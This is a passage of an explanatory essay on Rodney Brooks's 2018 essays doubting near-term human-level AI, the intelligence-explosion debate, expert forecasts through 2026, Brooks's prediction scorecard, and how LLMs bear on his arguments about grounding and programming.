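# Rodney Brooks's "Steps Toward Super Intelligence" and the case against near-term AI forecasts

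## The essays and the forecasts they answered

*Steps Toward Super Intelligence* is a four-part essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on how far artificial intelligence (AI) still had to go, in 2018, to match a human being. Brooks thought this would take at least a hundred years and probably several hundred. Many technologists and some AI researchers expected it to take a few decades, and a handful expected much less. They were all forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general competence of a person. Brooks uses AGI and "human-level AI" interchangeably. Superintelligence, which he spells as two words, is AI well beyond human level.

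Brooks is a roboticist who joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, spent ten years directing its AI laboratory and the larger laboratory that grew out of it, and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His best-known idea is behavior-based robotics, in which a robot runs many simple layers of control at once instead of relying on a complete central model of the world. Each layer links sensors to motors for one kind of behavior. In an essay on why people mispredict AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that AGI is of course possible in principle, and that he would not have gone into the field if he thought otherwise.

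*Steps Toward Super Intelligence* is the second-to-last entry in a series on the future of robotics and AI that he began in August 2017. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, explains that it started as a single piece and that he cut it in four when it kept growing. The roboticist Sabine Hauert (2018), in *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI*, lists all four parts under one date, July 15, 2018. The title is a homage to *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Each part has a list at its center, as Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, sums up:

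- Part I: four past approaches to AI, namely symbolic reasoning, neural networks, traditional robotics and behavior-based robotics.
- Part II: two jobs to replace the Turing test, an eldercare worker and a services logistics planner.
- Part III: seven things, out of many, that AI found hard.
- Part IV: four goals for research, which are the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

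### Whom Brooks opposed

Part I criticizes two groups of people and names almost nobody. The first was made up of small research groups that had adopted the label AGI to distinguish themselves from ordinary AI. Brooks found the label redundant, since the founders of the field had wanted human-level machines from the start, and he accused these researchers of enjoying the thought of AGI too much to work on it. The second was made up of commentators who warned that superintelligence was nearly here and would probably destroy us. Brooks called them "hype-notists". As he described their reasoning, once AI reached human level it could take over AI research, using vast cloud computing, and progress would keep accelerating. He wrote that neither group had any idea how to build such a system.

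In the autumn he presented the same material at Oxford as the university's Strachey Lecture. Brooks (2018) singled out the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*, then the astronomer Martin Rees, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Much of this was teasing. He read out titles of Bostrom's papers to suggest that Bostrom was afraid of nearly everything, and he complained that a physics professor at MIT who worried about AI had never given a talk on the subject there. His one remark that bears on when AGI will arrive was that surveys of the field had put the median guess at 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence. He called both numbers "very optimistic". He attributed the first of these surveys to Bostrom, evidently meaning the one that Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

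Brooks also told the audience that he might just be a grumpy old man, and that he had worked out his own list of steps partly to check whether he was.

### The case for expecting it soon

Brooks's opponents had better arguments than his sketch of them suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, gave several in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, had published an essay arguing that runaway self-improvement is impossible. Yudkowsky routinely asks anyone who claims to prove that AGI cannot exist, "Why doesn't your argument rule out humans?" Brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so such objects are possible. Brooks accepts this but disputes how soon AGI will arrive.

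Optimists could extrapolate from the trend in computing power. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Bostrom estimated that the human cortex performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directed a Swiss AI laboratory, noted that computing had become roughly ten times cheaper every five years for 75 years, a factor of a million billion. He put the upper limit for all ten billion human brains at 10^30 operations per second, or 10^20 per brain, which is a hundred to ten thousand times Bostrom's estimate. If the trend continued, that difference would shift a forecast by only ten to twenty years.

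Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, told the magazine that by 2029 computers would match people and then quickly pass them in the areas where people were still ahead. Hardware alone can't justify that date, because a computer as powerful as a brain is no use until somebody knows what to run on it. Bostrom made the same point, saying that algorithms were harder to predict than hardware. He would only call "a small number of decades" credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.

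But the algorithms were improving too. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, kept succeeding at tasks that hand-written programs had handled poorly. Brooks himself gave examples at Oxford. He said speech recognition had been pretty bad five years earlier, but an Amazon Echo could now transcribe speech despite accents and a noisy room, because the networks had learned better ways of processing the signal than engineers had designed. He also recalled that most AI researchers were surprised in 2014 when Google's networks captioned a photograph as a group of young people playing frisbee.

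Yudkowsky's favorite example was the board game Go. The program AlphaGo had learned from many human games. Less than two years later AlphaGo Zero, with a simpler design and no human games, taught itself to play far above any human in three days. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why some future system couldn't surpass our understanding of how to reason or do science in the same way. This is the weakest step in the case as it stood in 2017. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, but few scientific questions offer such clear results to learn from. Yudkowsky expected someone to distinguish Go from everything else in this way, and asked why anyone should suppose the distinction would hold.

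The intelligence explosion is the idea that AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing progress. In the version Chollet attacked, a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Chollet objected that the world is already full of self-improving systems, including science, and that their progress stays roughly linear because when one part improves, bottlenecks in other parts slow it down.

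Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, and that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. If AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster inside a computer, he argued, they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. AI might then progress only fifty times as fast, which he considered plenty. He also argued that we can't infer much about the limits of machines from the limits of human genius, because people are all small variations on one design, just as we can't judge whether anyone can build a rocket by looking at the cleverest chimpanzee.

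The fifty is a guess, and much depends on it. Yudkowsky wrote that his reply was meant to show that Chollet's arguments fail. He did not try to make the entire case for an intelligence explosion, and he gave no date for one. His argument concerns how fast AI would advance once machines do AI research well, so someone who accepts all of it could still agree with Brooks that this point is a century away.

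By late 2026 there were some measurements to compare with the thought experiment. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that the company's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A doubling is far short of a factor of fifty, but it is a real feedback loop of a kind that was mostly theoretical in 2018.

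### The dates, and what they are dates for

Technology writer Martin Ford asked the people he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt, 2018) to name the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered and five declined. In his May 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks compares the result with other surveys and revises his own answer.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a larger and more formal poll from 2026 of AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is a recorded conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

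| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 2017 | Computers match people wherever people are still ahead | By 2029 | IEEE Spectrum |
| Respondents at a conference on human-level AI | 2018 | Human-level AI | 37% said 5 to 10 years | Brooks |
| Future of Life Institute survey | Cited in 2019 | AGI | Around 2050 | Brooks |
| Ford's 18 interviewees | 2018 | At least a 50% chance of AGI | Average of 2099 | Brooks |
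| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | At least a 50% chance of AGI | 2200; in 2019 he preferred 2300 | Brooks |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As for the expert panel | Median of 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | Patel |
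| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Patel |

Brooks's essay is less precise about timing than the table suggests. Part I gives "a hundred years, or more" of concerted effort, then two hundred or five hundred, and finally "hundreds of years". A year earlier, when the magazine asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, he had rewritten the question so that the machines must be recognizably as intelligent *and as conscious* as people, and answered "well over 100 years". This is a stricter test than AGI. Part IV drops it and leaves open whether either of his two test systems would need to be conscious. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that he expected machines in 2029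 to be about as smart as a mouse.

Brooks worried that his answer of 2200 had skewed Ford's average, and it had, slightly. The other seventeen answers average about 2093, and if he had answered 2300, the overall average would have been about 2105. The economist Robin Hanson also expected a long wait. He told IEEE Spectrum that human-level computers would take two to four centuries, or about one century if someone managed to emulate a brain. But skeptics of the methods of 2018 did not all expect to wait centuries. Gary Marcus, the psychologist whose list of built-in mental abilities Brooks borrows in Part IV, shared Brooks's doubts about deep learning but guessed that machines would read and reason about new situations as fluently as people in only 20 to 50 years.

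Forecasts in large surveys of AI researchers have instead moved earlier since then. According to AI Impacts' table of such surveys, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The panel's date of 2050 is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the chance that a majority of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year that would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming agreement, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, half of the 80%, and the remaining 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century is one Brooks could accept.

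The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require the system to do any physical work.

The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. One result on software tasks isn't enough to estimate how far off the 2050 forecast is, but it suggests that 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early.

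Patel changed his forecast much more. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field soon after that. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers; in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics these systems are best at, because laboratories care whether a new method measurably improves a model and don't need a deep theory of why it does.

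Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", a version of the intelligence explosion in which the stock of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed and AI learns to use it far more efficiently, making about ten years of progress in six months. In the conversation Patel recorded, Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years because he thought the evidence did not support a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated during 2027.

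Even Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is 160 years earlier than the date Brooks gave Ford. Some of that gap comes from differences in the milestones. Brooks's idea of human-level AI includes a body. His eldercare robot has to lift and dress an adult, and one of his four goals is a child's manual dexterity. A system could meet the panel's definition of AGI without any of these abilities. But his other test, the logistics planner, has no body, and Brooks never gave it an earlier date.

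## Why Brooks expected a wait of centuries, and the replies

Brooks gets to "hundreds of years" by comparing AI with other problems that took a very long time and by finding serious faults in every method researchers had in 2018, not by calculating a date.

In Part I, Brooks also considers the possibility that people may never build a machine as intelligent as themselves because they are too limited. By analogy, if a robot dolphin swam out of the sea, nobody would suppose that dolphins had built it. But he tends to believe that the job is just very hard.

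### Slow precedents

Brooks suspects that human-level AI is one of those problems that take decades or longer to solve, and that it is more complex than gravitational-wave detection, fusion or chemistry. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. One of them, Rainer Weiss, had sketched the successful method 48 years earlier, in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in commercial use. Forecasts had put controlled nuclear fusion forty years away for more than sixty years. Chemistry took millennia to develop, even though anyone who turned lead into gold would have become rich. P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check, had been open in its current form for 47 years, even though it needs no engineering, "just thinking".

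Brooks's four examples aren't a fair sample, because he chose them for being slow. Only gravitational waves have both a clear start and a clear finish. Fusion and P versus NP were unfinished, so they give only a minimum time, and chemistry has no clear end point. The list shows that some hard problems take a century or more, but not how many do.

Part I also contains cases of faster progress. A robot that builds a map as it moves makes small errors in judging how far it has gone and turned, and the errors add up. Brooks and Raja Chatila independently published a remedy in 1985: when the robot recognizes a landmark it has seen before, it can work back through its observations and correct them all. By 1991, Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard had given the problem a better mathematical basis, under the name now shortened to SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). Within about fifteen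 more years, SLAM was good enough to form part of the basis for self-driving cars. Brooks attributes this speed to a well-defined problem, cheap robots, adequate computing power and researchers worldwide competing on performance. AI research now has the computing power and the competition, but human-level intelligence as a whole is not a well-defined problem.

P versus NP has become a weaker example. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Patel reports that an AI model has since solved another of them. The time people have already spent on a purely intellectual problem is now a poorer guide to how much longer it will stay unsolved.

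### Four approaches and a child

Brooks's second reason for pessimism is that none of the four approaches to AI looked close to human intelligence, alone or in combination. He acknowledges that his descriptions of the approaches are simplified, calling them "cartoons."

**Symbolic AI** stores facts as relationships between symbols. Given that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, a program can conclude that Fluffy is a mammal. Brooks replaces "cat" with g0537 and "mammal" with g0083, and the program works as before, because it only checks whether two symbols are the same. The people reading the output supply the meaning. Connecting symbols to things in the world is called the symbol grounding problem. Brooks compares it to learning Korean from a dictionary written entirely in Korean. A person might guess some words from their knowledge of human life, but an alien who had never visited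 Earth would have nothing to start from. The strength of symbols is composition, which means that one part of a system can pass its results to another.

**Neural networks** consist of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ … xₙ by weights w₁ … wₙ, adds the results, and converts the sum s to a number between 0 and 1 with a function such as f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of this function is f(s)(1 − f(s)), which is easy to compute and shows how much a small change in a weight would change the output. When the network mislabels a picture, the training program uses these slopes to adjust the weights, working backward from the output layer. It repeats this over millions of pictures, showing the network each one thousands of times or more. Brooks thought neural networks were the best of the four approaches at getting meaningful symbols out of raw perception, but that they "simply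 suck" at spatial understanding. He recalled that most researchers had abandoned them three times before the revival of 2006.

**Traditional robotics** builds a geometric model of the surroundings and plans a route or a movement through it. In 1979 a Stanford robot called the Cart needed about 15 minutes to advance one meter, and shadows moved enough in that time to confuse it. Coordinates are precise and easy to combine, but they contain almost no information about what the objects are.

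**Behavior-based robotics**, Brooks's approach, grew out of his frustration with such models. Insects get around well with few neurons, so he reasoned that evolution must have begun with simple links between perception and action. MIT's Cheetah 3 robot climbed stairs blind in 2018 because low-level behaviors detected a misplaced foot and corrected it at once. Behavior-based systems react within milliseconds and run continuously in the world, while the other three kinds mostly run when somebody wants an answer. But behavior-based systems can't make new plans as freely as symbolic programs can.

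Brooks then scored each approach from one to three on six qualities: composition, grounding, spatial understanding, rudimentary sentience (by which he means being part of the world and acting in it), handling ambiguity, and cognition. Possible totals ran from 6 to 18, and each approach got eight or nine. He gave a human child 600. The scores are Brooks's judgements rather than measurements. At Oxford, he introduced the table as a "really scientific study" and said it was a joke.

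Behind the joke, Brooks was making the serious claim that each method had a different weakness and nobody knew how to combine their strengths. LLMs have removed one of the weaknesses he named. He wrote that symbols appear only at the output of a neural network, with no way to feed them back in. An LLM adds the text it writes to its own input and continues from there, and it can also pass text to other programs.

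LLMs have also complicated the argument about grounding. Brooks pointed out that the network which captioned a photograph of people playing frisbee could not have answered questions about what shape a frisbee is, whether a person can eat one, or whether a three-month-old can play. An LLM can answer all of these, even if it learned only from text. Brooks would not have thought that approach promising, because it resembles learning from the Korean dictionary. The relationships between words evidently carry a lot of information about the world. Knowing that a frisbee is round is still different from finding one under a sofa and picking it up, so the problem Brooks described remains for robots.

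### Flight, and then the Moon

People often replied to Brooks with arguments about airplanes. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he mentions hearing one of two such arguments in each of the previous six weeks.

Some argue that AI needn't imitate people, just as airplanes don't flap their wings. Brooks partly agrees, and is willing to use whatever works, from engineering or biology. But he replies that the Wright brothers learned from birds, that the winglets on modern jets come from the continued study of flying animals, and that we still can't take off from the ground and perch in a tree.

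The other argument challenges his forecast more directly. Lord Kelvin and others declared heavier-than-air flight impossible less than a decade before the Wright brothers flew. Wings and engines already seemed good enough by then, and the Wrights succeeded once they had worked out control. Perhaps AI in 2018 was also one insight away, or perhaps deep learning was that insight. Brooks answers that AI is missing at least a hundred things as important as control was to flight.

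Brooks doesn't list the hundred missing pieces, and Part III names only seven problems. A count of missing pieces also doesn't give a date, since researchers can work on many at once and one discovery may supply several. Robin Hanson offers better support for a long wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many little things, with an occasional bigger one. He argues that if AI advances this way and nobody knows how much research remains, there is little reason to think we are five years from the end rather than halfway. This argument weakens confident short forecasts but doesn't support any particular long one.

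Brooks later made his own flight analogy in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, which compares deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He writes that deep learning will transform the world. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and another hundred years of improving airplanes won't get anyone there, so somebody has to invent the rocket. He adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is, and that on a large enough planet chemical rockets might never reach orbit.

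Brooks admits that he held the belief first and found the analogy afterward. The analogy fits poorly with his forecast, because the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. If deep learning reached its first flight in about 2010, the same 66 years would bring human-level AI in about 2076, well before the 2200 he gave Martin Ford. The analogy can't fix a date, as Brooks acknowledges when he writes that we can't estimate the difficulty of a technology we know nothing about. For the same reason, it can't support a wait of centuries. A reader objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while the space between present AI and human-level AI is full of useful partial minds from which we would learn how to build the rest. The reader preferred to compare AI with the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force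 and which chemists achieved gradually.

Brooks was less certain at the end of his *Strachey Lecture* (2018). He said it might take 150 years for someone to find the right way of thinking about the problem, but that we don't know how long.

### Building knowledge in, or learning it

The most important disagreement between Brooks and his critics is whether people have to discover and design each missing piece or one general method of learning can acquire many of them. A wait of centuries is believable in the first case but much less so in the second.

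Brooks argues in Part IV that researchers should build important abilities in ahead of time, as evolution did with color constancy, the ability to see an object as the same color under different light. He borrows a list of ten built-in abilities from Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
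- a distinction between a type and its individual instances
- the capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way to represent what objects can be used for
- continuity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, the recognition that a thing is the same wherever it appears
- weighing of costs against benefits

Brooks also asks machine learning enthusiasts whether they would want their payroll department to replace its spreadsheet with a neural network trained on millions of spreadsheets. They would rightly say no. But an LLM can write the formula and leave the arithmetic to the spreadsheet, so a system that learns doesn't have to do everything in its weights.

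Eight months later, Rich Sutton published the best-known statement of the opposite view, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, argues that search and learning win in the long run because they are general methods that can use ever more computing power. He describes a pattern that has recurred for 70 years. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps for a while and satisfies them, but progress levels off and someone else overtakes them with more computation. In 1997, a chess program using deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, from the 1970s, statistical methods also outperformed programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

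Sutton names space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as things researchers should stop trying to build in, and several of these are on Marcus's list. Yet Sutton also praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is itself a built-in symmetry, the translational invariance that Marcus asks for.

Brooks (2019) made this objection first among six in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton's post six days later. Most of the others also argue that human ingenuity has moved rather than disappeared. People design the network for each problem, put knowledge into the labels on the training data, and design special chips to run the result. The remaining objections concern the resources networks need. Networks need up to billions of examples where a person may need a handful, only very large companies can afford to train some of them, and the growth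 in computing power per chip is slowing. A self-driving car uses about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain.

One reader questioned this last comparison, arguing that if a person needs 10,000 hours to master something and a machine needs a few days, they use about the same total energy. Brooks answered that it takes 10,000 hours to become an expert, but children pick up many concepts in seconds. Another reader thought both men were right. Learned filters had beaten hand-designed ones in computer vision, this reader said, but the best systems would always combine learning with some built-in constraints. The difficulty was to find constraints that exclude wrong answers without excluding right ones.

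LLMs have since settled part of this dispute by showing that Sutton was right about where progress would come from. Nobody had to hand-build modules for objects, causality or cost-benefit analysis to get programs that can discuss all three. The big gains came from training general networks on more data with more computation. Two later studies cited in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* also support his view. One found strong adherence to Sutton's principles in twenty years of papers from a computer vision conference, and the other found that general methods of stabilizing training did much better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

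Brooks was right about the human labor and the expense. People designed the transformer, the network architecture behind LLMs, and wrote most of the text LLMs are trained on. Training a leading model costs far more than a university department can afford. But he was wrong to conclude that the labor and expense made this an unsustainable way to advance AI. When progress in chips slowed, companies filled data centers with more of them, and AI continued to advance.

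The exchange with Sutton attracted much more discussion than the 2018 essay. The computer scientists Michael Littman and Dave Ackley devoted an episode of their podcast to it (AIhub, *Computing up*, 2019). Bailey responded to both Brooks and Sutton in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019). Rodriguez-Labra sided with Brooks in *A Better Lesson* (2020), posted to a mailing list about AGI, and asked why a system should have to learn from nothing when we already know so much about the world.

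Direct replies to *Steps Toward Super Intelligence* are hard to find, even on LessWrong, Hacker News and Overcoming Bias, although Hauert wrote in August 2018 that the wider series was getting a lot of attention. A blog post of July 16, 2018, also called *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, describes the four parts as "uniformly excellent" and doesn't dispute anything in them. A commenter there thought Brooks had missed another reason for pessimism: computational AI might have a limit in principle, which researchers would fail to notice because they could always add another thousand test cases.

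### His record as a forecaster

Brooks has a public forecasting record, which most people in this debate lack. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. A few have a deadline, marked BY, and some are "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions have held up pretty well and that he was a little too optimistic overall.

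That summer he tidied up the list and judged seven more predictions before their dates arrived. He counted six as correct and one, a deadline for suborbital tourism, as too optimistic. The table gives a selection from his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
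| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Below 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city close; Brooks expects to miss 2031 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more often than weekly | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Both companies had paused flights; Brooks was too optimistic |
| People on Mars | NET 2032 | Brooks now calls this date wildly optimistic |
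| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts LLMs, from 2023 |

These predictions deserve credit because Brooks made them when companies were promising much faster progress. He recalls that some readers took great offense at his date for electric cars. But a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can fail only if the event comes early. If people never reach Mars, "no earlier than 2032" will still be correct. Only nine of the 43 predictions carry a deadline, so the list tests whether Brooks is too pessimistic much better than it tests whether he is too optimistic.

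In early 2025 Brooks also added a category for disputed cases, which he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers events that look like what he said would take much longer, but that fall short of what the companies promised. Driverless taxis are his main example. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what they should do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. It's reasonable to distinguish a car that drives itself from one that sometimes needs remote help. But Brooks judges his own predictions, so he can decide after the event what everybody had meant. In the 50-city prediction, however, he relaxed the definition against his own interest by allowing remote help.

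Of Brooks's predictions, the one about the "next big thing" bears most directly on AGI, and he grades himself generously on it. He also correctly predicted that the key paper already existed. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, had appeared in June 2017. He admits he had no idea that the big thing would be LLMs. However, he had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and LLMs are deep learning. In Part I he was confident that whatever made his essay look dated would be unknown to most researchers in 2018 and certainly not a hot topic. Most researchers may not have known about the transformer then, but deep learning was the hottest topic in the field.

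His good record therefore doesn't transfer easily to AGI. Most of his successful forecasts were about how soon companies would put a known technology on the roads or into orbit in large numbers, and for those he can draw on experience of manufacturing, regulation and customers. Human-level AI depends first on inventions that nobody can yet describe. He correctly predicted when the largest AI invention of the period would arrive, but not what it would be, and he expected it to come from a different method than the one that produced it.

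Brooks was once far too cautious even about deployment, though he had made no formal prediction. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, so the total grew 38% a year. He calls the scale of this growth very surprising.

### Four time scales

Brooks himself insists that invention and deployment run at different speeds. In August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separated four processes that he thinks people confuse:

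- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. After that, improvements may arrive every six months or so.
- Hype can grow from almost nothing within months. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later most of the AI advertisements on buses were for agents.
- Deployment at scale typically takes twenty years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway in 1987.
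- Reshaping the world economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment.

The figures for research don't readily imply a wait of centuries. If each new idea takes ten to twenty years, filling the time from 2018 to 2200 would require nine to eighteen of them, each started only after the last was finished. Brooks's main example, LLMs, was slower, with sixty years of research behind it by his count. But he traces LLMs in one line from the model neurons of 1943 through the deep networks of 2012, which makes it even harder to count them as something beyond deep learning.

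A reader asked in the comments whether the cycles were getting shorter, since cars took 50 years to become commonplace and generative AI might take ten. Brooks told the reader "You are wrong" and said this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone had also made in all his other examples. He compared the reader to people who believe they have been chosen to be alive when Jesus returns.

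Neither he nor the reader gave figures for this. Evidence could answer the question, for example a comparison of how long many technologies took to spread, including those that spread quickly. AI could also differ from the car because it already does part of the work of AI research, whereas cars never helped engineers design better cars. That may shorten the research stage while leaving factories, regulators and customers as slow as Brooks says they are.

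## Mental work: reading, programming, planning and understanding people

Brooks discounted AI's successes because he thought people confused performance with competence. Performance is doing well on one task, and competence is the general ability that the same success would show in a person. He argued that when Google's network captioned the frisbee photograph in 2014, people credited it with everything a person would need to know to write that caption. The network had only learned to turn colored pixels into strings of words. It could not take in a question, and nothing it had learned would have helped it answer one.

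Besides the questions about shape, eating and three-month-olds, Brooks's six questions included how far a person can throw a frisbee, how many people play at once, and whether today's weather suits a game. Current LLMs can handle these too, although the weather question requires the user's location and a forecast lookup, which chatbots with web search can do.

The distinction between performance and competence was right about the captioning network, but it is much harder to use against LLMs. Someone could call the six answers more performance, but then it's unclear what would count as competence. In Part IV, Brooks suggests that informed people should judge an AI after dealing with it at length, as they would judge a child, and not by a test score. By that standard, LLMs are competent at far more things than any AI that existed in 2018, though they have some odd gaps. Brooks ran into one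 the first time he used ChatGPT, while adapting a compiler to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that had plausible names but did not exist. This is odd because a programmer who could write such instructions from memory would normally know the library.

### Programming

Brooks was most emphatic about programming. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, he wrote that AI able to read, debug, improve and write code was "not even in the same galaxy". He raised the subject because of the intelligence explosion, in which an AI would improve itself by rewriting its own code. To do that, it would first have to understand the code.

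Brooks argued in part that real software is messy, with millions of lines in several languages whose rules change between versions. He also cited Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But this limit applies to people too. Brooks acknowledged that programmers manage with rules of thumb, experiments and mental simulation, which give them some confidence but no proof. Turing's result doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same.

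Brooks also pointed out that much of what code means to a reader is in its comments and names, which make no difference to how it runs. To show this, he wrote a one-line routine in the language C and replaced every name with a single letter. The routine reverses a linked list, a chain of items in which each item holds the address of the next. An equivalent routine in words is:

1. Call the original chain *todo*, and start an empty chain called *done*.
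2. If *todo* is empty, stop. The answer is *done*.
3. Make a note of the item that comes second in *todo*, if there is one.
4. Make the first item of *todo* point to the start of *done*, so that it becomes the new first item of *done*.
5. Let *todo* begin at the item noted in step 3, and return to step 2.

With three items, A, B and C, it runs like this:

| | *todo* | *done* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A → B → C | empty |
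| After one pass | B → C | A |
| After two passes | C | B → A |
| After three passes | empty | C → B → A |

Without the note in step 3, step 4 would erase the only record of where the rest of the chain is.

Brooks sent the single-letter version to two colleagues who often worked through other people's code. Both saw immediately that one letter must stand for a type of data he hadn't defined. One drew diagrams, then guessed a definition and tried running the routine. His program kept crashing, and he got only as far as guessing that the routine walked along a linked list. The other noticed that one variable held a value temporarily while two others changed, which suggested a swap. He also saw that the loop ended when the list ran out. He guessed that the routine reversed the list and confirmed it on paper. Once Brooks restored the names, both found the routine straightforward.

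Brooks reasoned that if any AI could understand either version, every programmer would already be using it. He then tested himself on a short procedure from Apple's TextEdit program. In a few minutes he worked out that it only decides which of two text encodings should come first and doesn't sort anything, despite the comment above it. He guaranteed that no AI of the day could have deduced this. He also concluded, apparently by mistake, that the procedure prefers encodings with one byte per character. Both the comment and the code put Unicode first, and most Unicode characters take more than one byte.

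Leading LLMs can now explain both pieces of code. List reversal is a standard textbook exercise, so recognizing it is weak evidence. A much harder test came in May 2026 with Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, which had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

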